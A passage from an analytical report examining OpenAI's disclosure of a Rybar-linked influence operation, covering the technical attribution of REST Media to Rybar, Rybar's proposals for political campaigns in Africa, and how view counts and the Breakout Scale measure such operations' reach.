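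The Rybar comments probably spread in a similar way, as ready-made texts passed to accounts with several different owners. That would explain the varied accounts, their other material and the missing seventh tweet, which an owner may not have used. The Telegram posts that quoted each other suggest a single operator somewhat more strongly, although channels in the same circle could also have agreed to quote one another. Sign-in records from X and Telegram, or evidence of payments, could settle the question. Until someone publishes them, the matches show that the accounts shared a supplier, but not whether their owners were employees, contractors or volunteers.

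### The server behind REST Media

The main user's comments for REST are stronger evidence of a link to Rybar if REST itself is connected to Rybar. For that connection, OpenAI relied on DFRLab's *Sanctioned Russian actor linked to new media outlet targeting Moldova*, published in September 2025, five days before Moldova's parliamentary election. REST presented itself as an investigative outlet and gave its location as Serbia. Its articles attacked Moldova's pro-EU president, Maia Sandu, and her party. The site named no editorial staff, and CyberScoop reported in *Researchers say media outlet targeting Moldova is a Russian cutout* that efforts to reach its operators had failed.

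Whoever set up REST took steps to hide. They registered restmedia.io on 20 June 2025 through a Finnish registrar and Njalla, a service that registers domains under its own name instead of the customer's. They also put the site behind Cloudflare, which relays traffic and so hides the address of the site's server. The X account and Telegram channel followed on 24 June.

DFRLab got around Cloudflare with Shodan, a search engine that scans devices connected to the internet and records how they respond. Shodan had recorded a server responding as restmedia.io at an IP address belonging to VK Cloud, a Russian hosting company. The server for Rybar's interactive map is in the same block of 4,096 addresses, and Rybar's main website also uses VK Cloud.

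A shared hosting provider is weak evidence, particularly when the provider is a large commercial company. In its own Armenian investigation ten months later, DFRLab ranked technical clues by strength. It counted shared tracking codes, author accounts and email addresses as strong evidence, and shared server addresses, page designs and images as supporting evidence. It treated a shared hosting provider as context, with no weight of its own. REST and Rybar used the same provider but different addresses, so by that standard their hosting could support a stronger clue but not establish a connection.

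The error pages of both sites displayed the logo of aaPanel, a free program for managing web servers. DFRLab noted that aaPanel is less widely used than rivals such as cPanel, which makes the match more notable, but it did not say how many other VK Cloud customers had installed it.

### Twelve sites out of 26,483

DFRLab did count the sites using another program, Pure-FTPd, which lets administrators move files to and from a server. Of the 26,483 Russian websites it found on VK Cloud, only twelve (0.045 percent) ran Pure-FTPd. Two belonged to Rybar, one was REST, and one was a women's forum called "Calendar for Women". The other eight were empty, had no substantive content or could not be opened.

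The rarity of Pure-FTPd is some evidence of a link between REST and Rybar. Besides REST and the two Rybar sites, nine of the other 26,480 sites used it, or about one in 2,900. If REST had no connection to Rybar and chose its software like a typical VK Cloud customer, it would have been very unlikely to use Pure-FTPd.

That figure exaggerates the strength of the evidence. Investigators comparing two servers can look at dozens of features, and they will naturally calculate the rarity of the ones that match. The software may also have come with something else the sites shared. If aaPanel installs Pure-FTPd as part of a standard package, for instance, counting both the panel and the file server counts the same clue twice.

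DFRLab put more emphasis on the settings. The REST and Rybar servers showed visitors the same lines, including a limit of fifty users, a fifteen-minute timeout and a notice that the system was private. DFRLab argued that websites were unlikely to choose the same non-standard settings independently. But all twelve Pure-FTPd sites had those settings, including the women's forum. On this host, the settings therefore add no evidence of a link to Rybar beyond the fact that a site runs Pure-FTPd. They look like a template, a possibility DFRLab mentioned.

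Of the eleven sites other than REST, two are Rybar's and eight are unidentified. A rough estimate therefore puts Rybar's share between 18 percent, if none of the eight is connected to it, and 91 percent, if all of them are its sites. Even the lower figure is far above the share for VK Cloud as a whole, so the clue was worth following. But the range is too wide for the file server alone to support an attribution, and the women's forum shows that a site with no apparent interest in politics could have the same setup.

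### A folder called Rybar

The decisive evidence was in REST's images. Image files often contain hidden data, such as dates and folder names from the computer used to make them. Several images on REST's website contained the path "C:\Rybar на С\REST\", so someone had kept a REST folder inside a folder called "Rybar on C" ("на С" is Russian for "on C") on their computer's C drive.

DFRLab noted that the last letter looks like a Latin C but is the Cyrillic letter S. A simple explanation is that someone writing two Russian words had the keyboard set to Russian. Rybar's name in the path matters more than the letter, because an outsider with no ties to Rybar would have no reason to file REST's artwork under that name. A forger could have planted the path to discredit REST, but would have needed to get altered images onto REST's own site. A freelance designer who worked for both is more plausible.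 That would still mean REST and Rybar shared production staff, though it would not prove that Rybar owned REST.

Other traces give more information about the people who made the material than about their employer. One of REST's web addresses contained the words "crime", "culture" and "crisis" with a Cyrillic letter in place of each initial c. DFRLab thought this pointed to a Russian, Ukrainian or Belarusian keyboard, but Serbian also uses Cyrillic, and REST claimed to be in Serbia. The name of a graphic, "Иностранная поддержка центра3" ("Foreign support for the centre3"), is better evidence because it is in Russian.

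Of the 474 images that DFRLab collected, 54 had the same creation time, 16:37:02 on 11 April 2025 (UTC+3), and all 54 included the REST logo. Since the times agree to the second, the images almost certainly come from one template that designers reused, so the matching time stamps should count as one observation rather than 54. The shared time stamp does show that someone was preparing REST's branding ten weeks before registering its domain.

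DFRLab concluded that the work took place "within Russian timezone boundaries". Moscow is on UTC+3 all year, but so is Istanbul, and Chișinău, Bucharest and Kyiv are also on UTC+3 in April because of summer time. Serbia is on UTC+2 then. If the computer's clock was correct, the timestamp is evidence against REST's claim to be a purely Serbian project, but it cannot distinguish Moscow from Chișinău.

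REST's own statements removed most of the remaining doubt about its ties to Rybar. In its reply to DFRLab, quoted in the September 2025 issue of gnidaproject's *Disinformation update*, REST said that members of its team had attended a Rybar media workshop in Belgrade in 2024. It also acknowledged that Rybar had helped with infrastructure and content management and provided other "practical assistance", but denied that Rybar or anyone else influenced its editorial decisions. The Serbian journalist Vesna Veizovic, whom DFRLab had identified as one of the first people to promote REST, later acknowledged that she had an integral role in the outlet and confirmed that Rybar's team had helped. In April 2024 she had posted a photograph of herself at dinner with Zvinchuk.

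gnidaproject had also found the folder name and the similar server configurations in its own research. This is a useful check on DFRLab's reading of the files, although both teams were examining the same website.

OpenAI's account records, which neither team could have seen, show that the user who asked ChatGPT to polish Rybar's commercial offers was also generating comments for REST in August 2025. That was the month before DFRLab published, so the user could not have got the idea from the exposure. Generating publicity for individual articles also goes beyond the technical help that REST acknowledged. The case that Rybar helped produce and promote REST is very strong. The evidence is weaker on who chose the stories, and on whether REST was Rybar's own brand or a Serbian partner's project, since no one has published an editorial instruction from Rybar.

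### Amplifiers for hire and the end of REST

Reset Tech, a nonprofit that monitors digital threats to democracy, investigated REST separately. According to an Associated Press story carried by Newsday, Reset Tech's 36-page report found that REST paid "engagement farms" in Africa to promote its narratives through verified accounts on X. The report also found technical links to Russia in server addresses and website metadata. DFRLab, summarising the finding, described clusters of Africa-based accounts serving as "influence-for-hire assets". Neither AP nor DFRLab explains how Reset Tech established that REST had paid the farms.

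The finding is plausible because such a trade exists and has other customers. *Influence for Hire in Africa* (Cornelissen, Findlay and Scholtz, 2026) examines how it shapes elections and politics on the continent. Before Hungary's 2026 election, researchers at Clemson University found a network of commercial marketing accounts that had moved from advertising to politics and was amplifying Storm-1516 stories. Many of the accounts had metadata links to Nigeria or other parts of Africa. DFRLab then found at least seven accounts from the network in the campaigns against Armenia. It noted that it was odd for accounts in places such as Uganda, Cameroon and Ecuador to post breaking stories about Armenian politics within minutes of each other.

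For the same reason, investigators should be cautious about identifying a client from the accounts it uses. Reset Tech linked the network around REST to Storm-1516. When gnidaproject saw Storm-1516's usual promoters sharing REST's articles, it at first assumed that the outlet might belong to John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer whose fake news sites serve that operation. It also suspected a connection with the GRU. After DFRLab published the folder names and Veizovic confirmed Rybar's help, gnidaproject concluded that Dougan was unlikely to be involved. An X account called @its_The_Dr promoted REST in 2025 and was among the most closely connected accounts in Storm-1516's Armenian campaigns. This overlap shows that REST and Storm-1516 reached the public through some of the same people, but it is much weaker evidence that they took orders from the same office.

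REST kept operating for six months after it was exposed. It continued publishing about Moldova after the election, when several other Russian operations had largely stopped. Around 31 October 2025, restmedia.io went offline, probably because Njalla, which legally owns the domains it registers for customers, had taken it back. Someone registered restmedia.st the same day, and gnidaproject noticed that the new site revealed less about its infrastructure.

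On 28 March 2026, REST announced that it was closing because of "sustained and coordinated pressure". gnidaproject attributed the closure to a lack of readers, reporting that most of the site's articles had drawn fewer than a thousand views. The announcement came a month after OpenAI disclosed its ban on the Rybar accounts, but REST's stated reason was too vague to show whether the ban contributed to the closure.

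## Planning documents: the proposals for campaigns in Africa

The person who generated comments for REST Media also used ChatGPT on behalf of Rybar to translate, edit and discuss proposals for political campaigns in Africa. OpenAI described the prompts in one paragraph and published none of the documents, so any account of this work depends heavily on OpenAI's wording.

### The requests

In one prompt, a user asked ChatGPT to translate into English a list of services that Rybar could offer to unnamed clients. Rybar would run X and Telegram accounts and a bilingual "investigative journalism" website about Africa, place paid articles in French-language media, and supply a network of amplifiers. Rybar was capable of much of this, given its own large accounts, its help for REST Media and the undeclared accounts that posted the main user's comments. No evidence published so far shows that it paid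 for articles in the French-language press.

Russian officials could have read the list in Russian, so the user probably wanted the English translation for a foreign client or a middleman who dealt with one. It is unknown whether anyone sent it.

In another prompt, a user asked the model to edit a proposal for what OpenAI took to be "a deployed election interference team", apparently in Africa. The team would work online, build a network of local agents and organise large events. "Deployed" could mean that the team was already in the country or that Rybar would send it once a customer agreed. The second meaning seems slightly more likely because an established team would already have agents, but a newly arrived team, or one asking for money to expand, might have written the same thing.

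The user also discussed an information campaign focused on the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC), but OpenAI did not specify its theme or which side it would have helped. The user also asked about the electoral process in Burundi and Cameroon, which on its own is an ordinary factual question. For Madagascar, the user outlined options for a campaign, including inflaming protests on the ground, which carried a more obvious risk of violence than the other ideas described here.

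### What ChatGPT contributed

The list of services and the election proposal already existed when users asked ChatGPT to translate one into English and edit the other. A freelancer could have done both jobs, but would then have known about the plans.

| Subject of the prompt | What the user wanted from ChatGPT | Source of the ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Services for clients | Translation into English | An existing list |
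| Election interference team | Editing | An existing proposal |
| DRC | Discussion of an information campaign | Unclear |
| Burundi and Cameroon | Facts about the electoral process | No plan described |
| Madagascar | Work on options for a campaign | Apparently the user |

OpenAI wrote that the user's prompts "sketched out" the options for Madagascar, so the idea of inflaming protests there seems to have come from the user. OpenAI did not describe ChatGPT's answers, so it is unknown whether they added other ideas.

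OpenAI described the bilingual website and the French-language placements as services on offer. The Record blurred that distinction by listing them among Rybar's plans for interference campaigns. An offer of services is no evidence that work on them had begun.

### Up to $600,000 a year

OpenAI put the estimated annual budget of the most ambitious project at up to $600,000. It did not identify the project or say whether the figure included a profit for Rybar.

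This was a very large sum for Rybar. Zvinchuk claimed to spend 4 million rubles a month in 2022, or 48 million a year. That was $800,000 at about 60 rubles to the dollar, the rate implied by figures Meduza published that November, or about $620,000 at the early 2026 rate of about 77. The project would therefore have cost between three-quarters of Rybar's claimed budget and nearly all of it. The Bell put Rybar's costs lower, at no more than $50,000 a month, or $600,000 a year, and on that estimate one African contract would have doubled the size of the business.

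The proposal looks even more ambitious when compared with the company's accounts. According to IStories (2024), an independent Russian investigative outlet, the two founders registered Rybar as a limited company in 2023, and its revenue that year was 18.7 million rubles. That is about $220,000 at the year's average exchange rate, little more than a third of what the project would have cost. The accounts may not cover a full year, and donations or payments to individuals may not have passed through the company. Even so, a firm of this size had a strong motive to seek such a contract and would have needed to hire many more people to fulfil it.

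### Four countries and no dates

The African prompts have no published dates, so they could have come before or after the REST request of August 2025. The timing matters because politics in all four countries changed quickly, or seemed likely to, around then.

Cameroon held a presidential election in October 2025. The authorities declared that Paul Biya, who had ruled since 1982, had won an eighth term. His main rival also claimed victory, and people died in the protests that followed. A question about Cameroon's electoral process would look like preparation for a campaign if it was asked in the summer of 2025, but in November it might have been background for a Rybar post about the news.

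Burundi had elected a parliament in June 2025, when the ruling party won all the directly elected seats, and its next presidential election was due in 2027. Election services offered there would have been too late for the parliamentary vote or very early for the presidential one. The DRC had no national election due until 2028, but there was a war in the east, where rebels backed by Rwanda captured the two largest cities, Goma and Bukavu, in the first weeks of 2025. An "information campaign" in the DRC could have concerned the war, the country's minerals, its relations with the West or something else.

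In Madagascar, young people began protesting against water and power cuts in late September 2025. Within three weeks, soldiers had overthrown President Andry Rajoelina and Colonel Michael Randrianirina had taken charge. If the Rybar user wrote about inflaming protests before September, they were proposing to create unrest or feed growing grievances. If they wrote during the protests, they were trying to exploit them. Inflaming protests after the coup would have been an odd aim for a pro-Kremlin group, because Randrianirina was on good terms with Moscow, where Vladimir Putin received him in February 2026. No evidence connects Rybar with the protests, which had an obvious local cause.

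### Russian campaigns that did take place

Russian operatives had worked in Madagascar long before. The best record of their work is a leak of 76 internal documents, 1,431 pages in Russian, sent anonymously to the editor of The Continent, a pan-African newspaper. The documents came from a network run by Prigozhin's former employees and known to its members as the Company. Peruchon, Layan and Álvarez Jurado (2026), in *Propaganda Machine*, report that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, had taken over direct supervision of the network by the end of 2023. They and their partners authenticated the files through open-source research, comparison with earlier investigations and European security sources.

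*Maintaining friendly powers at all costs* (Layan and Peruchon, 2026) describes the Madagascar files. Before the 2018 presidential election, the Russian strategists backed the incumbent, Hery Rajaonarimampianina, but then found that his support was no higher than 8 percent. They switched to Rajoelina, who, according to the documents, repeatedly promised closer relations with Russia. Eleven other candidates were to stand in the first round and then rally behind him in the second. Rajoelina won, and the strategists congratulated themselves on having changed the result.

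Layan and Peruchon could not establish whether the Russians had organised the bloc of eleven or joined an effort already under way. Once in office, Rajoelina gradually moved away from Moscow. For the 2023 election the Company drew up a plan, which failed, to accuse him of corrupt ties with Russia, in the hope that Western sanctions would force him to ask Russia for help again.

Facebook had exposed part of this activity by 2019. The European's *Facebook suspends accounts tied to Putin ally for meddling in Africa* reports that the company shut down campaigns linked to Prigozhin that posted about local news and geopolitics. Some of the accounts dated back to 2014. The campaigns targeted eight countries, including Madagascar, Cameroon and the DRC. A Russian operator had therefore already targeted three of the four countries in the Rybar prompts, though a newcomer could have picked them out of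 press reports.

Nearly everything in Rybar's proposals has a counterpart in the Company's files or in other documented Russian work in Africa, usually with a known price. Africa Confidential's *How Moscow wages social media war* (2026) counts 700 stories that some 35 outlets published at Russia's instigation in the first nine months of 2024, for $250 to $700 each. Morocco World News reports 516 articles for August 2024, costing about $340,000 in total, or roughly $660 each. The two counts almost certainly cover different articles, but the prices are fairly consistent. At $660 each, $600,000 would have bought about 900 articles and left nothing for agents or events.

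Agents could be hired cheaply. Ephrem Yalike, a journalist in the Central African Republic, earned more than his usual monthly salary by writing three articles for Russian employers at $50 each. He later reported on organised anti-UN protests, then fled the country by dugout canoe after his employers suspected him of being a mole and threatened his life. Forbidden Stories' *In the Sahel, journalists, activists and NGOs in the crosshairs* describes the Company recruiting journalists and infiltrating NGOs and activist groups elsewhere in the region. Street activity also cost little. Morocco World News mentions graffiti and organised protests, with a single item in Angola priced at $3,400.

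*War 'tour', football and graffiti*, a BBC investigation published in The Namibian, describes a more elaborate event, a seven-day press tour of Russian-occupied Ukraine for bloggers and reporters from eight countries. Russian state media and officials under Western sanctions organised the tour, and the guests also visited the Moscow headquarters of African Initiative, the Russian state-funded agency.

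The Company spent about $7.3 million in the first ten months of 2024 on campaigns in some 30 countries. That averages about $25,000 per country per month, but the money was unevenly spread. In May 2024, the Company set aside nearly $100,000 for the Central African Republic, part of it for a radio station. Rybar's largest project works out at $50,000 a month, which would be about twice the Company's average per country if the project covered one country, and about half if it covered four.

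Others had already done everything Rybar proposed, so its plans were feasible. But the plans are weak evidence of what Rybar itself could do, because a salesman with no experience of Africa could have assembled them from published investigations.

### No Bell, from prompt to newspaper

The user's work did reach the public in "No Bell", the other African case in OpenAI's February report. The name is a pun on "Nobel" and refers to an article proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize. The user said explicitly that the article was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team.

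The same user generated posts for Facebook Pages that posed as African news outlets. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a Russian network "posing as grassroots news". ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes, reports that Meta removed 37 accounts and 29 Pages that targeted Angola, Ghana, Kenya, South Africa, Mali, Nigeria, Togo and Uganda. None of these countries appears in the Rybar prompts.

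The user's longer articles went to real news websites, many of them under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin. According to his biography, he had a doctorate from the University of Bergen and a post at the "International Centre for Political and Strategic Studies". OpenAI searched Norway's national research archive and the Bergen university library and found no trace of him. A photograph supposedly of Godsin also appeared on a St Petersburg law student's profile on a Russian legal networking site.

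Code for Africa, a data journalism nonprofit, investigated further. *AI 'expert' exposed* (2026), published in the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard, reports that the University of Oslo told the nonprofit that the master's degree in Godsin's biography does not exist. Code for Africa's analysts confirmed 42 Godsin articles, published 77 times on at least 27 websites in eight countries. (ADF Magazine, also citing Code for Africa, gives 38 articles and 73 publications, perhaps from an earlier count.) Of the 77 publications, 45 were on platforms belonging to Independent Media, South Africa's third-largest media group. Vanguard had also run Godsin pieces, which it removed after Code for Africa contacted it.

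One article claimed that the United States was secretly sending aid to Orania, a South African town that admits only Afrikaners. The Sunday Independent published it in September 2025 and retracted it "fully and unreservedly" on 3 October. By then the story had spread, and a YouTube channel with nearly two million subscribers repeated it. Another site, The South African, had labelled a Godsin article as partner content and later promised tighter control over paid material. The label is weak evidence that someone may have bought the space, as Rybar's list proposed to do in French. OpenAI rated No Bell's spread a category higher than Fish Food's because of such placements.

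It is less clear who directed the articles under Godsin's byline. Code for Africa found that several appeared within days of African Initiative pieces on the same subjects. In March 2025, for example, African Initiative reported an ultimatum to South Africa's ambassador in Washington, and two days later a commentary under Godsin's name discussed the ambassador's supposed expulsion. The timing may point to a link, but any pro-Russian commentator might have read African Initiative and reacted. OpenAI did not attribute No Bell to African Initiative or to any other organisation.

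There were many others like Godsin. *Umbrae Ex Machina* (2026), a study by the American network-analysis firm Graphika, identified 35 invented reporters and nine fake experts who promoted Russian interests, mainly in English- and French-language African outlets. Their work or quotations appeared on 138 websites between 2021 and 2026. A client who wanted pro-Russian articles in the French-language press could evidently have got them whether or not Rybar was involved.

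OpenAI looked for activity on the ground that matched Rybar's proposals for Africa and found none. In No Bell, by contrast, the investigators could follow a text from the prompt to a Facebook Page or a newspaper, check the author's degree and watch editors withdraw articles.

### A sales pitch, or a plan in progress

OpenAI, which had read the documents, called them "sales pitches". Most of what it disclosed supports that description. The list was for unnamed clients, someone wanted it in English, and the prompts covered countries with little in common politically. A seller preparing to meet a possible customer might well need ChatGPT to explain how Cameroon votes, while a team already working on an election there would be unlikely to.

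A few details suggest that the plans were more than a sales pitch. OpenAI's word "deployed" may mean that a team was already in place. The idea of inflaming protests in Madagascar is more specific than a brochure needs to be, and the country did have street protests in 2025. Rybar was also doing comparable work in Moldova at the time by helping REST, so it could do more than write proposals.

OpenAI's failure to find activity matching the proposals is only limited evidence that they remained a pitch. In June 2024 the South African politician Helen Zille publicly denounced a forged letter bearing her signature. The leaked files identified the Company as the forger, but Layan and Peruchon published that finding only in March 2026. Zille said her party had suspected organised campaigns but never foreign interference. If a national party leader could not detect Russian operatives working against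 her from rented offices in Johannesburg, a technology company searching from abroad could easily miss a few agents in Bujumbura. It would more easily spot large public events, but might not be able to identify their sponsor.

Under either reading, it is unclear who would pay. In the Company's files, the money usually flows from Russia to Africa. Its agents reported, for instance, that an official of Namibia's ruling party had asked them for $118,000 to pay 10,000 activists on election day. Rybar's proposals were written for a client with up to $600,000 a year to spend. A Russian state body could afford that but would not need an English translation. A wealthy candidate or a company with mining interests might need both the translation and the service, but no such customer has been identified.

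Even a written plan from an organisation with staff and money may come to nothing. In 2023 the Company drafted a scenario for a military coup in Senegal, but no coup took place. Its reports of success are also unreliable. The network listed a campaign called "DA Racists", aimed at South Africa's Democratic Alliance, among its achievements, but analysts working with The Continent later found only 214 posts. Peruchon and colleagues noticed that the people who wrote the documents regularly took credit for other people's work and left out their own failures. These people were writing for their superiors, and someone writing for a paying customer has at least as much reason to exaggerate.

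Records of spending would show better than any proposal whether the plans were carried out. The Company's files include some 200 pages of expense reports, staff biographies and copies of airline tickets to Bamako and Johannesburg. Forbidden Stories, the journalists' consortium behind the investigation, published a map that distinguishes countries where it confirmed Company units on the ground from those where it found only campaigns. Equivalent evidence for Rybar would be a signed contract, a payment from a client, travel by its staff or wages for local recruits. The registration of a bilingual website about Africa would be initial evidence, and outsiders could look for it themselves.

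OpenAI may already have useful evidence in the rest of the user's history. ChatGPT refused to help the Chinese user with a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. Investigators then found one of the hashtags named in the report on several platforms. OpenAI mentioned no such follow-up in the Rybar case. A progress report on agents or events in Africa would be strong evidence that a campaign had begun. The lack of one would be weaker evidence that no campaign had begun, since a team in the field could have written its reports in Russian without ChatGPT.

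## View and follower counts: how far the posts travelled

The African proposals left no trace that outsiders could measure, but X displays a view count for each post. OpenAI used those counts to compare the six tweets it had found that came from one prompt, each on a different X account. The most viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and the least viewed had 57. On 26 January 2026, the account with the most viewed tweet had over 600,000 followers, and the account with the least viewed had 827.

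OpenAI argued that follower counts were a more likely explanation for the difference than the use of AI, since all the tweets came from one batch. The February report gives a similar example from Cambodia, where scammers used ChatGPT to write their advertisements. OpenAI thought a key reason people responded was that the scammers had paid to target the advertisements at particular men.

### What six tweets can prove

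The large account had about 2,600 times as many views as the small one and about 725 times as many followers. It drew roughly one view for every four followers, while the small account drew about one for every fourteen, a difference of some 3.6 times. At the large account's rate, the small one would have had about 200 views instead of 57. Audience size could account for most of the gap in views, but something else must have helped the large account or held back the small one.

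The six tweets came from the same prompt, in the same language and probably from the same model, so a better prompt cannot explain why the top tweet did well. But the texts were all different, and one may have been better written than the others. OpenAI also did not give the posting times. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (2023), which tracked view counts, found that a typical tweet collected half its views within 80 minutes, so a tweet posted while the account's followers slept could miss much of its audience.

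Followers and views can also be bought. Bought followers would lower an account's views per follower because they don't read posts, while bought views would raise the figure. The large account's higher rate could mean that it had attentive readers, that X recommended the tweet to strangers, or that someone paid to promote it. X's view count doesn't show which. The count also includes repeat views by the same user and posters' own views of their posts, so it isn't the number of people who saw a post.

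OpenAI published only the highest and lowest counts. With the other four, readers could have tested its explanation that views depended on audience size. That explanation would be much stronger if views rose steadily with followers across all six accounts, and weaker if an account with 50,000 followers had drawn only 100 views.

The comparison is least informative about how AI writing affected views, because all six tweets were AI-generated. The 2,600-fold gap would be the same if AI writing had halved or doubled every tweet's views. To measure the effect, OpenAI would have needed human-written tweets from the same accounts. A rough comparison may have been possible, since some of these accounts apparently also posted material that OpenAI's models had not written, though another company's model could have written it.

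Researchers have compared AI and conventional material on a larger scale. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) examines reach and engagement using 82,076 posts that X users had corrected through Community Notes, the platform's crowdsourced fact-checking system. This sample is a poor guide to Fish Food because users can only correct posts they notice, and few people notice a tweet with 57 views. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) also relies on Community Notes, and it covers images and videos, whereas the Rybar tweets were short texts.

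### How X picks an audience

Followers help an account's posts spread on X, but they do not alone determine how far the posts travel. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) describes the code that X published in March 2023. In that version, when a user opens the "For You" timeline, the system gathers about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half from accounts the user follows and half from other accounts. A simple statistical model narrows these down. A neural network then estimates how likely the user is to reply to, repost, like or otherwise react to each remaining post, and those estimates largely determine the order.

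Under these rules, a tweet from the large account could enter over 600,000 timelines as a post from a followed account, while a tweet from the small one could enter only 827. Both then competed on predicted engagement. The other half of the pool was also open to small accounts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) found that Twitter's algorithm showed people tweets from accounts with a lower median number of followers than the accounts in a chronological feed.

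*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), an audit of Twitter just before it became X, found that accounts gained exposure in the algorithmic feed if they posted more agitating tweets, but lost exposure if they posted more political tweets or more links to other sites. Propaganda is usually both agitating and political, so the feed's effect on Rybar's exposure is hard to predict.

Two other studies seem to contradict OpenAI's explanation, but neither is strong evidence against it. *Followers do not dictate the virality of news outlets on social media* (2024) found that over short periods, the size of a news outlet's following did not determine how likely its engagement was to grow. A large page can still get far more engagement than a small one, even if both are equally likely to double it. *The Single-File Test* (2026), a series of 17 experiments posted on X, found a strong negative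 correlation (-0.83) between followers and views, because the earlier posts, from when the account had fewer followers, had done better. Timing can easily distort such a small comparison, so the result is weak evidence about followers in general.

OpenAI's wording, "more likely", is therefore fair. The 725-fold difference in followers probably affected views, but two tweets are not enough to measure how much.

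Posting in bulk does not guarantee an audience. A ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement wrote in a status report that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3 percent, had received over 300 shares or comments. When OpenAI looked for the unit's campaign against Japan's prime minister, it found YouTube videos with no more than four views.

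### REST on TikTok, Rybar in Romanian

The largest measured audience for material connected with Rybar was on TikTok, where OpenAI reported no matches. DFRLab used data from the monitoring company Osavul to count 3.11 million views and 469,000 reactions for REST Media's coverage of Moldova from August to early September 2025. Only 2,340 of the views were on Telegram. The Telegram count covers only the accounts Osavul had identified, so it may leave out the three channels that posted the main user's comments about REST.

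Nearly all the TikTok views came from one video and its reposts. In it, H.D. Hartmann, whom pro-Kremlin media had quoted as a Romanian analyst, promoted a REST article and told viewers in Romanian that Germany was subjugating Moldova through political foundations. His account had about 76,200 followers, so the video drew around forty views per follower, compared with a quarter of a view per follower for the most popular Rybar tweet. Reposts by other accounts explain part of the gap, and so does a difference between TikTok and X. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) explains that most TikTok views come from a feed that shows posts to people who do not follow the author, so follower counts are a poor guide to reach there.

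The video had more views than Moldova has inhabitants, and many of the viewers may have been in Romania.

On X, four posts promoting REST drew more than 700,000 views. They came from two accounts that had previously promoted other Russian operations. The posts averaged about 175,000 views, close to the figure for the best Rybar tweet. They can't serve as the missing human-written control because nobody has established who or what wrote them.

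Channels that Rybar may not control also spread its public posts. DFRLab's *Romanian channel launders sanctioned Russian content for domestic audiences* describes News Time Romania, which translates foreign material and presents itself as independent alternative media. It published Rybar's content about 1,195 times on Telegram and 31 times on TikTok. The Telegram items made up less than 2 percent of the 66,791 posts the channel made between 2023 and February 2026. The channel had 3,584 subscribers on Telegram and 1,865 followers on TikTok. DFRLab considered it significant for its steady use of sanctioned sources rather than for its audience. DFRLab did not report that Rybar paid for or arranged the translations, and the channel could have copied public posts on its own.

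### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rated Fish Food's reach on the Breakout Scale, which grades influence operations from 1 to 6. Ben Nimmo set out the scale in *The Breakout Scale*, published by Brookings in 2020, when he was director of investigations at Graphika. He later became an investigator at OpenAI.

Nimmo explained the scale further in an essay for *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators*, a collection by Smith, Bateman and Jackson (2022). An investigator asks how many platforms an operation's material is on and how many communities it reaches. Platforms include social networks, traditional media and the statements of celebrities. A community is a group of like-minded people, such as the members of a Facebook group or the readers of a local newspaper, who get their news or other content from a common source.

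| Category | How far the material has got | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Twitter bots that retweet only one another |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on over 300 platforms and forums, mostly without attracting real users |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before mainstream media reported on it |
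| 4 | Uncritical reports in mainstream media | A 2017 Los Angeles Times article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| 5 | Celebrities, including politicians | British opposition leader Jeremy Corbyn presenting leaked documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
| 6 | A direct effect on policy or events, or a credible risk of one | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that the Indian Chronicles operation had run |

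An operation reaches Category 4 if a news outlet brings its claim to new people without questioning it, even if the outlet doesn't endorse the claim. Nimmo ranked celebrities above the media because a candidate who repeats a story will probably get many outlets to cover it, and a pop star can take it to people who never follow the news. To reach Category 6, an operation must show, in specific detail, the intention and apparent ability to cause a real-world effect.

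OpenAI put Fish Food at the top end of Category 3 because Rybar's main Russian-language Telegram channel had 1.4 million subscribers and many of the other X and Telegram accounts had tens of thousands of followers. It did not choose Category 4 because it had not seen mainstream news outlets amplify the content. The African proposals could have raised the rating to Category 6 if a team in Madagascar had been preparing to inflame protests, but OpenAI found no sign of one.

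The 1.4 million subscribers do not by themselves raise this rating, because under Nimmo's rules a partisan page with a huge following can still be in Category 1 if its posts never spread beyond those followers. The rating depends on whether the outside accounts reached different communities, and OpenAI did not explain how it counted those communities. Several of the accounts that gnidaproject identified belonged to the circle that also distributes Storm-1516's stories, and their followers may overlap heavily. A strict investigator might treat them as one community on two platforms, which is Category 2. The posts in Russian, English and Spanish are better evidence for Category 3, since they are unlikely to share many readers.

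The rating also depends on what counts as part of the operation. Vlad Filat, a former prime minister of Moldova, shared a REST article, according to DFRLab. If REST's publicity counts as part of Fish Food, his post could be a Category 5 moment, because Nimmo counts politicians as celebrities. But Filat was already campaigning against Moldova's government, and no evidence connects his post with anything ChatGPT wrote. Nimmo recommended rating a long campaign as a series of moments, but OpenAI gave Fish Food a single rating. Nimmo described Spamouflage, a Chinese operation, as a consistent Category 2 with occasional jumps to Category 5, such as when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted one of its videos to 1.7 million followers.

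### Why smaller operations ranked higher

Two other operations in the February report, "No Bell" and "Trolling Stone", had tiny followings but reached the low end of Category 4. No Bell's most popular Facebook Page had about 3,000 followers. "Trolling Stone" was OpenAI's name for the campaign for Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian guru detained in Argentina.

The name refers to a feud with the Argentine edition of Rolling Stone, which had called Rudnev an "extravagant guru" and described his group as an exotic and disturbing cult. Users of the banned ChatGPT accounts then generated complaints about the magazine's journalism. These appeared under its posts about music, including one about a singer on its cover. OpenAI traced parts of the campaign to Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and connected the Pakistani part to a for-hire actor. The users also wrote short news stories for Facebook Pages that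 posed as Argentine outlets. All the Pages were created on 14 and 15 October 2025. They typically had a few hundred followers, and their posts usually drew fewer than ten reactions, comments or shares.

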